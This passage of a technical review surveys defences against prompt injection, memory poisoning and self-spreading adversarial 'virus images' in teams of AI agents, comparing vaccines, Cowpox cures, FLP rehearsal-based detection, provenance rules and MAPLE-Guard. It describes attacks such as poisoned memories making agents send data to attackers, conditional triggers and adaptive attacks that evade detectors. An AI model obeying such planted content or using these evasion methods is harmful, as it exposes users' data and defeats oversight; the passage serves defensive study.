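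An agent with no records can learn only after an attack succeeds and somebody notices. In the experiment, the benchmark correctly reported up to ten successful attacks and ten false alarms for each agent. A real user might not discover for weeks, or ever, that the agent had sent a file to the wrong person.

A vaccine reduces this early risk. Three volunteers who used AI agents heavily, but had not seen the attacks, each wrote three records for every kind of agent. With these records in place, the cumulative attack success rate was low from the beginning and was 2.0% after 80 attacks.

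The vaccine also made agents less useful. On AgentDyn, vaccinated agents completed 52% of tasks on average when there was no attack, compared with 63% for both undefended agents and agents that started with no records. AgentDyn requires agents to follow helpful instructions from third parties, and the volunteers' general rules presumably blocked some of those instructions. Rules learned from actual incidents didn't reduce task completion on this benchmark. The planted memories of Peigné and colleagues caused almost no measured loss of usefulness either, but their test didn't ask agents to finish long tasks.

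### From one agent to a team

AgentAntibody protects single agents. Weng and colleagues gave each kind of agent its own library and didn't test messages between agents, so their results aren't direct evidence about β or about an outbreak.

If every agent in a team started without records and learned only from its own experience, each would have to be infected once before it was protected. The current infection rate might fall, but the cumulative rate could still reach 100%. Sharing records would help because one reported attack could protect the whole team, and the libraries are small enough to share easily. However, they describe what one user allows, and another user may want the opposite. A mistaken or malicious record would also spread to every agent.

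Peigné and colleagues tested a team of only seven agents and vaccinated all of them, so they did not measure the effect of vaccinating only some. The herd immunity calculation suggests that vaccinating a few agents would do little unless their warnings also protected the others. Active vaccines might provide this protection, because the warnings become part of the unvaccinated agents' prompts.

### Example screenshots

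Both studies used text only. In 2025, Yang and colleagues tested a visual version of a planted memory. They put a few example screenshots in the prompt of a GPT-4o agent, each with a written answer that first listed anything suspicious on the screen and then chose an action. Some examples contained an attack and others were harmless, so that the agent wouldn't flag everything as suspicious.

The examples reduced the success rate of deceptive pop-ups from 58.3% to 5.1%, and of hidden web-page elements from about 42% to between 3.5% and 17.0%, depending on the type. When there was no attack, task success rose from 40.3% to 45.8% in one setting and fell from 87.7% to 84.8% in another. Protection was better when the agent looked for risks before planning its action.

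*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on a newer open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Its pop-ups look like ordinary sign-in, verification or permission requests, and nothing visible shows that the button leads to the attacker. For an agent that sees only screenshots, four examples lowered the share of runs in which the attacker reached the final goal from 92.0% to 36.9%, but an adaptive attack raised it back to 69.8%. For an agent that also reads a list of the page's elements, the examples gave no protection. The attacker reached the final goal in 89.3% of runs without them and 90.9% with them.

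The weaker result doesn't show that the method has stopped working on the original attacks, because both the pop-ups and the model differ from those in the 2025 test. But the agent and the examples stayed the same during the rise from 36.9% to 69.8%, so that rise shows how much of the protection depended on the attacker not adapting. The examples also protected best against what they depicted. They include a refusal to enter login details, and even the adaptive attack succeeded on only 46.7% of login pages.

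The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes EchoSafe, which keeps a memory of reflections on earlier cases and uses it to adapt safety decisions about images and text. The survey treats EchoSafe as evidence that memory can influence these decisions, but not as a general guarantee. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) shows that image memories can also be attacked through invisible changes to pictures.

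### A picture with no readable intent

No published work tests these vaccines against a virus image, and there are reasons to expect them to fail without major changes. Both Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used visible pop-ups, and the latter explicitly excluded pixel changes. AgentAntibody begins by copying a passage of text and describing its intent. If the terrarium picture contains an optimised perturbation, there is no passage to copy, and an accurate description of the picture would mention only a plant. Including the virus image in the vaccine as an example could even be dangerous, since the image might take effect when the model reads it.

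In *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025) instead keep a memory of a language model's internal activations on known attacks and harmless prompts. They compare a new prompt's activations with the most similar ones of each kind and classify the prompt by whichever group is closer. Two agents then simulate and check a response, and the result goes into the memory.

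A virus image might leave a recognisable trace in a VLM's internal values even if nobody can tell what the image is meant to do. However, Leng and colleagues tested only text prompts. Their paper also gives the average accuracy as 98% in the abstract but 85% in the introduction. The method needs access to the model's internal values, which users of a closed model don't have. An attacker with the model's parameters could also optimise the image to keep its internal values close to those of a harmless picture.

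*JailDAM* (2025) already works with images, comparing their CLIP embeddings with stored descriptions of unsafe concepts such as violence. This should help against pictures that show something harmful. It seems less suited to a virus image, which the attacker optimises to have an embedding close to the agents' ordinary plans. That embedding might resemble one from a picture of furniture or a plant.

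The software could also examine the action the model proposes after reading the picture. If the terrarium picture makes Omarquy's model write a call to the mail tool, the intent is readable in the call even though it isn't in the picture. A record could describe that intent, note that the user didn't request the action, and describe its effect on the task, and the software could block the call before it runs. AgentAntibody already links its feedback to actions, so this would be a fairly natural extension. But it would provide only resistance, so Omarquy could still pass the virus image on.

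## Finding and deleting the infected item in an agent's memory

A cure image leaves the virus in the agent's album, and a vaccinated agent may behave well but still pass the virus on. Deleting the virus image would solve both problems if the software could find it. Ma and colleagues built a defence for this called Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP). It relies on a symptom that is hard for an attacker to prevent, because an infected agent keeps retrieving the same picture and producing the same text whatever the conversation is about.

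FLP uses no training or gradients. It only runs the agent's own model on the agent's own album, so it could in principle also protect agents that use a closed model. Cowpox can't, because building a cure requires the parameters of the retrieval encoder.

### Rehearsed conversations

Before Omarquy starts a new round, the software takes four invented personas from a pool, each with a name, a gender and some personality traits, and puts them in two pairs. In each pair, one persona asks and the other answers, following the usual steps of plan, retrieval, question and answer. Omarquy's model plays all four personas using Omarquy's album, and no picture leaves the agent.

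If Omarquy is healthy, a persona who loves music might choose the grand piano, and one who loves gardening might choose the terrarium. If the album holds a virus image, the two personas still write different plans, but the retrieval module returns the virus image for both, and both conversations end in the same harmful sentence.

The rehearsal exposes the model to the virus image, so an agent with a mail account would have to rehearse with its tools switched off. Otherwise, the image could cause the agent to send mail during the rehearsal.

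### Why four personas need two measures

The software measures how varied the rehearsals were. Let σ be the number of persona pairs and *P*(*I*) the share of pairs that retrieved picture *I*. The retrieval entropy is

$$E=-\sum_{I}P(I)\ln P(I)$$

and the semantic diversity is one minus the average similarity between the conversations *C*<sub>j</sub>, after an encoder has turned them into embeddings:

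$$S=1-\frac{2}{\sigma(\sigma-1)}\sum_{j<k}\mathrm{sim}(C_j,C_k)$$

The software treats the agent as infected if both values are at or below their thresholds. Each threshold is a chosen percentile of the corresponding value among agents in systems with no virus.

By default there are four personas, so σ is 2 and the entropy formula has only two possible results. If both pairs retrieve the same picture, *P* is 1 and the entropy is 0. If they retrieve different pictures, each picture has a *P* of one half and the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. A threshold of ln 2 would flag every agent, so the entropy condition effectively checks whether both pairs retrieved the same picture.

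Healthy agents sometimes choose the same picture by chance. If each pair picked evenly among ten pictures, they would agree 10% of the time. Ma and colleagues wrongly flagged close to that share of healthy agents, 12.3%, when they used entropy alone. The text helps to distinguish chance agreement from infection, because two personas who choose the same picture will probably say different things about it. Using both measures, FLP wrongly flagged 6.8% of healthy agents and found 95.4% of infected ones.

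That last figure is a little odd, because requiring both conditions can't identify more infected agents than the 91.3% identified by semantic diversity alone. The thresholds or the simulations must have differed between the tests.

The number of personas matters a great deal:

| Personas | Infected agents found | Healthy agents flagged | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4% | 26.4% | 1.0 |
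| 2 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 90.8% | 7.3% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 5.5% | 3.1 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 5.5% | 4.0 |

With one or two personas, the check flags infected and healthy agents about equally often. Two personas make a single pair, for which the entropy is always 0 and the diversity formula divides by zero. The code must therefore differ slightly from the printed formulas. It may pool pictures from several simulated rounds, which the paper mentions, and the entropy could then take more than two values. The personas must also differ from one another. When all of them were identical, the check found only 22.9% of infected agents.

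### Deleting the newest picture or searching by halves

After flagging an agent, the software compares its latest rehearsals with those from the previous round. A sharp change in what the personas say suggests that the virus has just arrived, so the software deletes the newest picture and chat record. If the conversations are uniform but haven't changed much, the virus has probably been in the album for some time, and the software has to search for it.

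The software splits the album into halves and repeats the rehearsals with each half. It stops searching any half that looks healthy and further splits any half that looks infected. When a group that looks infected has three pictures or fewer, the software deletes the whole group.

Ma and colleagues tested the deletion step on 1,000 agents, of which 40% had two virus images, 40% had one and 20% had none. FLP removed 97.7% of the virus images and kept 80.6% of the harmless images. Deleting the newer half of each album removed only 51.7% of the virus images, about the share expected if they were spread evenly through the albums.

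Most of the harmless pictures seem to be lost because the search deletes pictures in groups. It splits an album of ten into fives and then into groups of two and three, so even with a perfect diagnosis it would delete one or two harmless pictures along with each virus image. If the virus images were placed at random and the diagnosis never failed, the search would keep about 80% of the harmless pictures, almost exactly the reported share. Smaller groups would save more harmless pictures but would be harder to diagnose. If a group has only one picture, every persona retrieves it and the entropy is always 0.

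In normal use, the loss per infection could be lower. The software checks an agent every round, so it should catch most infections while the virus is still the newest picture, in which case it deletes only that picture.

### Infection rates with every agent defended

The main test simulated 128 agents running LLaVA-1.5 for 64 rounds, with four agents infected at the start. Ma and colleagues tried eight strengths of attack. In the worst case, with a six-pixel frame, seven agents (5.47%) had misbehaved at least once by the end, including at least three that were not infected at the start. In five of the eight settings, no agent ever misbehaved, because the software had deleted the virus images before the first real chat. No more than four agents (3.12%) misbehaved in any one round.

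FLP also stopped outbreaks that began with up to 32 of the 128 agents infected. The infection rate rose briefly, then fell to zero within two or three rounds. Larger albums led to slightly more infections, probably because the search was less precise.

These results fit the spread equation. With β at 0.9, deletion alone has to remove the image from at least 45% of carriers per round to stop the spread, and FLP found between 88% and 100% of infected agents, depending on the attack. This leaves a wide margin, provided that FLP can catch a virus in a later round after missing it once.

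FLP also allowed no infections on InternVL2-8B, InstructBLIP-7B or Qwen2-VL-7B, all with a pixel limit of 16. But the infection results for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP are identical to two decimal places, both for the undefended attack and for Cowpox. Two different models are very unlikely to match on all seven percentages in the Cowpox row alone, so one set is probably a copy. Until the table is corrected, it provides evidence for only three of the four models.

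### What false alarms and rehearsals cost

Across the eight attacks, 5.7% to 7.1% of healthy agents were flagged. Even these low rates produce many false alarms, because most agents are healthy most of the time. In a population of 128, a rate of 6.8% gives eight or nine false alarms per round, and about four per agent over 64 rounds. With only four carriers at the start, false alarms would outnumber real ones from the first round. An agent can lose some harmless pictures with each false alarm.

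The published precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is about 86%, but it comes from a test with many more infections. Ma and colleagues say that 70% of the 800 agents in that test were infected. Their precision and accuracy figures fit only if 30% were infected, so they seem to have swapped the infected and healthy shares.

The doubled running time is relative to FLP with one persona, which already includes a rehearsal, so the increase over an undefended agent is probably larger. A rehearsed exchange takes three model calls, for the plan, the question and the answer, so two pairs need six. In a real round, an agent makes one or two. The defence would therefore multiply the number of model calls by about five, excluding any search of the album. Ma and colleagues suggest running the rehearsals while the agent is idle, which would hide the delay but not reduce the computation.

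### Does a cure make agents repetitive?

Ma and colleagues mainly object that Cowpox replaces one dominant picture with another. They argue that as the cured share of the population approaches 100%, the variety of retrieved pictures shrinks towards that of the cure alone, which is close to zero. Wu and colleagues had already conceded that a cure can make conversations monotonous, but didn't measure the effect.

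The retest measures it by adding up the entropy of the retrieved pictures over all rounds so far and dividing by the same sum for a system with no virus. These are the results for a pixel limit of 16:

| Model and round | Attack, no defence | Cowpox | FLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, round 16 | 57.9% | 74.8% | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.5, round 64 | 27.2% | 42.1% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL, round 64 | 32.6% | 34.2% | 95.8% |
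| InternVL2, round 16 | 51.9% | 57.3% | 87.2% |
| InternVL2, round 64 | 14.1% | 18.2% | 54.4% |

Because the measure is cumulative, some of Cowpox's loss comes from the early rounds, when the virus was still dominant. But on LLaVA-1.5 the current infection rate had fallen to 7% by round 24, and Cowpox's figure still dropped from 52.7% at round 32 to 42.1% at round 64. If the normal level stayed roughly constant, the agents kept only about a third of the normal variety in the second half of the run. The cure must account for most of that later loss, so the objection is sound. However, the loss is much smaller than the near-total collapse expected from the theoretical argument.

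Agents with a cure discussed fewer pictures, but their conversations were as varied in meaning as those in a clean system. A measure of this variety averaged 0.54 with Cowpox, 0.51 in a clean system and 0.23 under attack. The average content still shifted by 0.18 with Cowpox, on a scale where a clean system scores 0, compared with 0.10 with FLP and 0.58 under attack.

FLP preserves diversity less well than the paper claims. Ma and colleagues write that it preserves diversity across all the models and cite its averages for three of them, but omit InternVL2. Diversity on that model fell to 54.4% by round 64 even though no agent was ever infected. With no virus or cure circulating, the most likely cause is FLP itself, which may have deleted too many harmless pictures. The diversity table also contains an error, since every row for the 12-pixel frame repeats the row for the six-pixel frame.

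### The retest of Cowpox

In the retest, nearly every agent became infected despite Cowpox. In seven of the eight settings on LLaVA-1.5, more than 95% of agents had misbehaved at least once by round 18. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, that share was between 84% and 92% at round 32 and never reached 95% within 64 rounds.

The four initial infections explain only part of this. Wu and colleagues describe an attack that starts from one agent. Starting from four should make the outbreak happen three or four rounds earlier, but it should hardly change how far the outbreak spreads, as their test with more initial carriers showed.

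The virus images in the retest also seem to have been more contagious. Without a defence, they reached 95% of agents by round 13, compared with rounds 20 and 35 in the two reliable rows of the earlier study. A faster virus infects more agents before the first cure appears. Ma and colleagues don't state which kind of cure they used or how many agents ran Cowpox, and that number had a large effect in the earlier study.

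In the remaining setting, with a pixel limit of 16, Cowpox did better in the retest on the current rate, which peaked at 40.6% compared with about 70% originally, but 94.5% of agents still misbehaved at some point. In both studies, therefore, Cowpox's main weakness is that it comes too late to prevent most first infections, whether the final share of agents infected is 90% or 100%.

The comparison between Cowpox and FLP is much less informative, because every agent in the FLP tests ran the defence. Cowpox's protection spreads from a few defended agents to the rest, while FLP directly protects only the agent it runs on. Other agents benefit only in chats where that agent would otherwise have passed on the virus. Ma and colleagues didn't test partial deployment. By the earlier herd immunity calculation, about 89% of agents would need FLP to stop the virus from spreading among the others.

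### An attacker who knows about the rehearsals

Ma and colleagues argue that FLP should withstand an adaptive attack, but they didn't test one. They reason that a virus image needs to have the same effect in every conversation, but would need to have varied effects to escape FLP.

A rough calculation supports them on retrieval. Suppose the attacker weakens the virus image so that agents retrieve it only half the time. If the two rehearsed pairs choose independently, both will pick it in a quarter of the checks, so the image survives three chats on average before the software deletes it. The agent asks in half of those chats and retrieves the image in half of the chats where it asks, so it infects 0.75 others, and the outbreak dies out. If agents retrieved the image a fifth of the time, each infected agent would infect about 1.1 others, counting normal album turnover, so the image would barely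 spread.

The text is a more promising target for an attacker. FLP flags an agent only if the conversations are uniform as well, so an image that agents always retrieve could go undetected if they still talk normally. Three of the failed attacks in Gu and colleagues' experiments behaved much like this. An attacker could make a virus that stays harmless in most conversations, or one that adds a tool call to otherwise ordinary replies. FLP might still catch some of the agents carrying such a virus, because two chats about the same picture resemble each other somewhat, but how many it would catch is unknown.

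### What remains after deletion

A deleted picture may already have left traces elsewhere. FLP's published binary search procedure removes pictures from the album but does not clear the chat history, so harmful text could remain there for up to three rounds. Descriptions that other agents have stored or turned into plans would last longer.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which an agent learned new skills from its earlier ones over several rounds, and some of the early skills were harmful. Deleting only the harmful early skills recovered little of the lost performance. Deleting everything derived from them as well recovered more, but not all of it, and required perfect knowledge of which skills were derived from which. To clean up properly, a system has to record the origin of each memory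 when the agent stores it.

### Authority tied to origin

Software that records where a memory came from can limit what the memory is allowed to cause without judging whether its content looks malicious. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) develops this idea for a single agent with tools. In the paper's example, an agent reads a web page with an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent saves a summary in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent finds what looks like its own note and sends the list.

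Louck's software labels each memory by where it came from: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. Anything derived from an untrusted memory is also labeled untrusted, including a summary that sounds harmless or the output of a trusted tool that repeats the memory.

Before the agent makes a payment, changes settings, sends data or takes another consequential action, the software checks where the decisive value, such as an address, came from. If the address came from an untrusted memory, the action can go ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the address or the user approves that exact action. Repeating the address in several untrusted memories doesn't count as confirmation.

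The guarantee is that no untrusted memory can cause a consequential action in any other way. Louck checked this with a program that tries every possible sequence of steps in a small model of the system, with three memories and at most two sessions. None of the 3,270 reachable states violated the guarantee. An argument checked partly by machine and partly by hand extends the result to systems of any size.

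The proof assumes that the labels are correct. An attacker who takes over two independent trusted sources can still succeed, and did in 67% of trials in Louck's simulation. The software also has to identify which memory supplied the address. In one of his supporting experiments, it did this by comparing text, but he acknowledges that an attacker could evade this check by disguising the value.

With the defence in place, none of 4,032 attacks on eight language models succeeded, compared with 31.2% on undefended agents, and the agents completed as many legitimate tasks as before. An attack counted as successful only if an untrusted memory caused a consequential action, which the rule forbids, so the tests mainly show that the software applies the rule correctly and that agents can still do useful work under it. Users have to give an extra confirmation when too few trusted sources can support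 a value.

The rule could stop a virus image from making Omarquy mail the calendar to an address the attacker chose. It wouldn't stop Omarquy from producing an offensive sentence, because Louck excludes plain answers. It also wouldn't stop Omarquy from passing the picture on, because the guarantee doesn't cover memories that agents share. Louck expects the approach to extend to pictures but tested only text. Users may also upload pictures that someone else made, and a label based on the channel would then give an attacker's picture the user's authority.

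### Gates between private and shared memory

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address teams of agents in *MAPLE-Guard*. They point out that one agent can influence another without sending it a message, by writing a memory that later enters a shared store. Their software checks a memory when an agent writes or retrieves it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent reuses it.

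At the first three points, the software calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 from eight signals. The memory's source and its history of passing between agents make up 44% of the score. Most of the rest depends on wording, such as claims that the memory is "verified" or instructions to choose a particular answer. A score of 0.48 is enough to block retrieval, and 0.34 is enough to keep a memory out of the shared store. The software adjusts its trust in each memory after a task that used it, and a failure lowers trust by more than a success raises it.

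Xiong and colleagues tested teams of eight agents, with an attacker controlling three. The table gives their results for the model gemma-4-31B. Each cell shows the share of tasks the team got right, followed by the share of the other five agents' outputs that were wrong after the agent retrieved a poisoned memory. PIGuard is a filter that screens retrieved text for injected instructions.

| Benchmark | No defence | PIGuard | MAPLE-Guard |
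|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 22.0% / 75.1% | 14.7% / 55.6% | 56.2% / 5.8% |
| LongMemEval | 38.2% / 67.8% | 55.4% / 4.1% | 42.3% / 0.7% |
| AppWorld | 24.1% / 68.8% | 24.8% / 0.3% | 95.3% / 0.0% |
| CSQA | 75.1% / 28.7% | 78.5% / 22.5% | 78.7% / 21.8% |
| InjectAgent | 14.8% / 84.4% | 60.5% / 32.3% | 33.3% / 56.1% |

MAPLE-Guard greatly reduced the damage on three of the five benchmarks but did worse than the simpler filter on InjectAgent. Measured damage can also fall without the team getting more tasks right, because a wrong answer doesn't count as damage if the agent no longer retrieves poison. On LongMemEval, damage fell by 67 percentage points, but the share of correct tasks rose by only four points.

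The extra gates seem to help. On AppWorld, a version that checked memories only at retrieval got 65.0% of tasks right, compared with 88.4% for the full system in the same test. On LongMemEval, removing only the gate to shared memory raised damage from 0.9% to 14.5%, more than removing any other single gate did. The benefit was much smaller in larger teams. Damage fell from 26.5% to 23.2% with 30 agents, and from 24.3% to 21.8% with 50.

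Xiong and colleagues, unlike Louck, prove no guarantee, and their results depend on unusually good feedback. The software used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether each task had succeeded, which a deployed system couldn't do. Without that feedback, the share of AppWorld tasks completed correctly fell from 88.4% to 67.7%. The attackers also didn't know about the defence, so they had no reason to avoid the phrases it looks for.

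A virus image contains no such phrases, so its score could come only from its source, its history and distrust of the agent that stored it. Together these could add up to at most 0.46, just below the limit at which the software blocks retrieval. The software could still keep the image out of shared memory, and it might block retrieval later if tasks that used the image kept failing. In the pairwise chats of Gu and colleagues, however, images pass directly from one private album to another, so they would never reach the check on shared memory.

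## Whether the assumptions behind immunity hold

The case that a team of agents can become immune rests on five premises, whichever defence is meant to provide the immunity:

1. Some agent recognises the attack.
2. The remedy works on attacks that nobody has seen before.
3. The remedy acts faster than the attack spreads.
4. An attacker who knows the remedy can't cheaply outdo it.
5. Nobody can abuse the remedy itself.

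Experiments support the first three assumptions for one kind of attack, a virus image that makes every carrier repeat the same offensive sentence, although Cowpox does poorly on the third. There is much less evidence on the last two, and the best of it comes from attacks on single agents.

### A harmful answer that looks ordinary

If a virus image made agents describe a poisonous houseplant as safe for cats, Cowpox's inspector would probably let the claim pass because it sounds helpful. Wu and colleagues tested the inspector only on openly malicious text and ordinary chats. Fixed rules about wording are even weaker. In a small test by Qiao and colleagues, a filter blocked any reply that contained a secret code, but a prompt that got the agent to write the code in a different format defeated the filter in all five runs.

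A defender can look for an image's spread instead of its harmful effects. To spread, a virus image must keep being retrieved over other images, whatever it makes agents say, and FLP relies partly on this sign. An operator who can see many albums could also count copies, since an image that reaches half the albums within 20 rounds is suspicious even if every answer about it seems harmless. Nobody seems to have tested this method, which would also flag cures and popular benign images. In a system spread over phones and vehicles, there may be no operator who can see enough albums to use it.

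An image that causes harm only under a rare condition is a harder case. If agents always retrieved the image, but it changed their answers only when the conversation turned to invoices, which happens in one answer in a thousand, it would still spread as fast as any other virus, because a carrier doesn't have to misbehave to pass it on. By round 24, nearly every agent would carry the image, but hardly any would have misbehaved.

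With four defended agents out of 128, only one answer in 32 comes from a defended agent. On average, 31 harmful answers would go by before a defended agent saw one, which would take about 500 rounds. FLP's two rehearsed conversations would include the rare condition in about 0.2% of checks. In the other checks, both pairs would talk normally about the picture, so FLP could easily miss the infection.

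This argument is inference, because neither Wu and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested a conditional image. Such an image might also be hard to build, since it has to stay harmless in almost every conversation and still work in the rare one where it is triggered. A defender could delete any image that is retrieved repeatedly, without requiring other evidence, but this would cause more false alarms.

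### Attacks that nobody has seen before

A filter trained on examples can fail against attacks that don't resemble them. Zhang and colleagues tested web agents on two kinds of malicious pop-up. The first kind, taken from an earlier benchmark, openly stated the attacker's goal, and several defences cut its success rate to nearly zero. Zhang and colleagues designed the second kind to look like ordinary requests, and three of the detectors flagged none of them. With a fourth detector, WARD-2B, 87.0% to 91.5% of these attacks succeeded, about as many as with no defence.

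After Zhang and colleagues retrained the WARD-2B detector on their own attack pages, it stopped every attack on those fixed pages. But it also flagged 39% to 77% of legitimate pop-ups with a similar design, up from 1% before retraining. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The test also did not include an attacker who had adapted to the retraining.

The remedies for virus images have the advantage of not needing examples of attacks in advance. Cowpox builds each cure from the virus image just encountered, and FLP takes its thresholds from healthy agents. Both should work on a new image if it spreads through retrieval and has visible effects. The evidence is still narrow, because both sets of experiments vary the frame width and pixel limit of an attack method from 2024.

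Two virus images at once are a harder test, because a cure for one may not work on the other. The software tunes the cure for the first virus to the plans that agents write when their histories contain that virus's harmful text. An agent repeating the second virus's text would write different plans, and the second virus could outscore the cure on those plans. A defended agent would then have to catch the second virus separately. Wu and colleagues tested Cowpox with ten viruses but don't report how often a cure for one virus worked on another.

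FLP could also miss an infection when an album holds two viruses. If each is equally likely to be retrieved, the two rehearsed pairs retrieve different pictures half the time, and the agent then looks healthy. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because each chat passes on only one picture, so the next agent would start with a single virus, which FLP usually detects. Ma and colleagues cleaned albums with two virus images, but they don't state whether the two had different harmful targets.

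### Remedies that need time

Even in simulation, most agents are infected before Cowpox's cure reaches them. A real deployment could do worse, because in the simulation Cowpox flags the virus, runs the optimisation and puts the cure in the album within a single round of chat. Real agents would keep talking while a defender's computer built the cure. If that took two extra rounds, the number of carriers could more than double.

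FLP is much faster, but its check has to finish before the agent's next chat. An agent that answers requests continuously would have to either delay them or skip some checks, which would give the virus more chances to get through.

If agents had to hold each new picture for a few rounds before passing it on, an outbreak would still grow, but more slowly, leaving more time to catch it with an inspector or a rehearsal. This delay is untested and would hinder teams that need to share pictures quickly.

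### Attackers who know the defence

Defences against jailbreaks and injection have a poor record against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks designed for each defence, with plenty of computing power, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

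Two of the twelve defenses, marking text with special symbols and repeating the user's request, resemble methods that Lee and Tiwari tried against self-copying prompts. In a standard set of fixed attacks, attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An automated search for stronger attacks raised the success rate above 95% against both defenses. Participants in a competition of more than 500 people also found 265 attacks that beat marking and 178 that beat repetition.

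*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks can reduce the share of jailbreaks that detectors catch to nearly zero, and that harmless prompts that sound malicious cause false alarms. An inspector like Cowpox's could therefore miss adaptive attacks and build cures for harmless conversations.

Zhang and colleagues provide the closest evidence for agents that read images. Their attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its parameters, and could make at most ten attempts per page. The table shows how often the attacker achieved its final goal, first with fixed pages and then with adapted ones. DeAction is a guard that checks each proposed action against the user's task before the action runs.

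| Defence | Agent that sees only screenshots | Agent that also reads page elements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% (fixed) | 89.3% (fixed) |
| WARD-2B | 91.5% / 96.1% | 87.0% / 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% / 78.3% | 15.9% / 80.6% |
| DeAction | 60.9% / 88.3% | 70.4% / 74.1% |

Adapted pages succeeded about 92% of the time on average, but adaptation accounts for only part of that. In 16 of the 21 combinations of agent and defence, the fixed pages already succeeded at least 87% of the time, so adaptation could add little. In the other five, it raised the success rate by between 4 and 65 percentage points. The largest increase was against SnapGuard, whose alarms came almost entirely from a check on how complex the image was.

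None of these attacks had to spread. A virus image does, which could make it easier or harder to adapt. Nasr and colleagues point out that automated methods that need little compute have broken defences for image classifiers more reliably than any person could, whereas automated attacks on language models are slow and often do worse than skilled people. A virus image gets retrieved because of its score under a public image encoder, so its maker can use the faster image methods for that step. But the image then has to beat the defence in every agent it reaches without further changes, while an attacker who adapts a web page has to beat one defence on one page.

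Ma and colleagues argue that Cowpox is especially vulnerable because the cure and the virus compete on the same score, so an attacker can optimise the virus further. The one adaptive test of Cowpox produced a second, smaller outbreak, which suggests that this attack can work, but less well than the first. Unlike a fixed filter, Cowpox can produce a new cure for each new virus, but the virus starts spreading before the cure does.

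FLP hasn't been tested against an adaptive attack. Given how the text defences did, it seems reasonable to expect that a determined attacker would substantially weaken both methods, though by how much is unknown.

### Whether a mix of models slows the spread

If a virus image works on only some models, running different models should protect part of the population. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the opposite case, "monoculture collapse", in which agents that are too similar make the same errors. It recommends checking whether agents share a base model, training data or instructions. It also warns that measures of variety can overstate how much agents differ, because agents may express the same idea in different words.

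The spread of a virus image depends more on the retrieval encoder than on the VLM. If half the agents ran a VLM that the image couldn't control, but every agent used the same encoder, the unaffected agents would still retrieve the image and pass it on. Nearly all the agents would then carry the virus, though only about half would misbehave. The unaffected agents could still reduce the spread somewhat, because harmful text in the chat history can help the image get retrieved, and they would add less of it.

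Using different encoders across agents should slow the spread, but by the earlier spread equation, stopping it takes many encoders. If the image passes with probability 0.9 from agents with the encoder it was built for and never from the others, and albums turn over in 20 rounds, two equally common encoders cut the reproduction number from 9 to 4.5, and it takes nine to bring it down to 1. If agents with the other encoders retrieve the image even as often as an ordinary picture, the number stays above 1 however many encoders there are.

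No experiment has separated the effect of varying the VLMs from the effect of varying the encoders. Gu and colleagues mixed only VLMs, Ma and colleagues ran one model at a time, and Wu and colleagues varied VLMs and encoders together. One of Wu and colleagues' encoders, DINO v2, learns from images without text, and they don't explain how they matched its output to the agents' written plans.

A more general model of contagion suggests that early results from a mixed team could be misleading. The model, from *Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics* (2026), isn't about AI. It describes individuals who differ in their balance between infection and recovery. This variety can make a highly contagious disease spread faster at first but leave fewer people infected in the end.

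A mix of models probably protects much less against requests that a model reads and obeys, such as a plausible pop-up, than against noise-like changes to an image. Zhang and colleagues took pages adapted to Qwen3-VL-8B and tested them unchanged on two models from other developers, Gemma-4-12B-it and Muse-Glimmer-30B. The attacks still succeeded in 84% to 95% of runs, averaged over the defences, compared with 97% to 98% on the original model. Optimised jailbreak images have transferred far less well between single models.

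### A remedy that spreads without consent

Cowpox's main practical advantage is that it also protects agents whose software the defender can't change. This creates a trust problem, because the operators of those agents never agreed to let someone else change what their agents retrieve. Their software can't tell a cure from a virus, since both arrive from another agent and both are optimised to outscore everything else in the album. Wu and colleagues write that Cowpox strengthens security "without introducing new threats", but they didn't test whether anyone could misuse it.

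A false alarm could cause harm without any attacker. Suppose two agents discuss a news photograph of a flood, and the inspector mistakes the answer for malicious text. The software then builds a cure for a harmless picture. It would tune this cure to an ordinary conversation instead of a harmful one, so the picture might spread more readily among healthy agents than a real cure does. The agents would then talk about floods much more than they should. The quality scores in the virus-free test might not reveal this, since an answer about the wrong picture can still be good.

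An attacker could try to cause such an alarm on purpose. If the defended agent repairs the suspect picture, the repair keeps the picture's content and raises its retrieval score. An attacker who got the inspector to flag a conversation about an advertisement might therefore get the defender to optimise and distribute the advertisement. This attack is also untested. Building cures only from pictures the defender has chosen would remove the problem, but would lose any useful content in the original.

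Because of these risks, it matters who may issue a cure. A company can decide this for its own system, but Kong and colleagues expect many tasks to involve agents from different companies. They list spoofing, where one agent pretends to be another, among the risks. An operator can hardly rely on what an agent claims about itself. Qiao and colleagues had GPT-4o and a Gemini model choose an agent for 106 flight bookings using descriptions that nobody had verified. When two descriptions differed mainly in tone, the models chose the more positive one about 98% of the time. Models might just as readily choose an agent that described itself as an approved source of cures.

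Digital signatures would solve part of the problem of trusting a cure. The issuer signs the image file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. An attacker who turned a cure into a new virus couldn't pass it off as the original, and operators could refuse cures from issuers they don't trust. But a signature doesn't show that an image is harmless. An honest issuer could sign an image whose repair had failed, and anyone who stole the key could sign any image. Ordinary resizing or compression would also invalidate the signature unless the system kept the original file.

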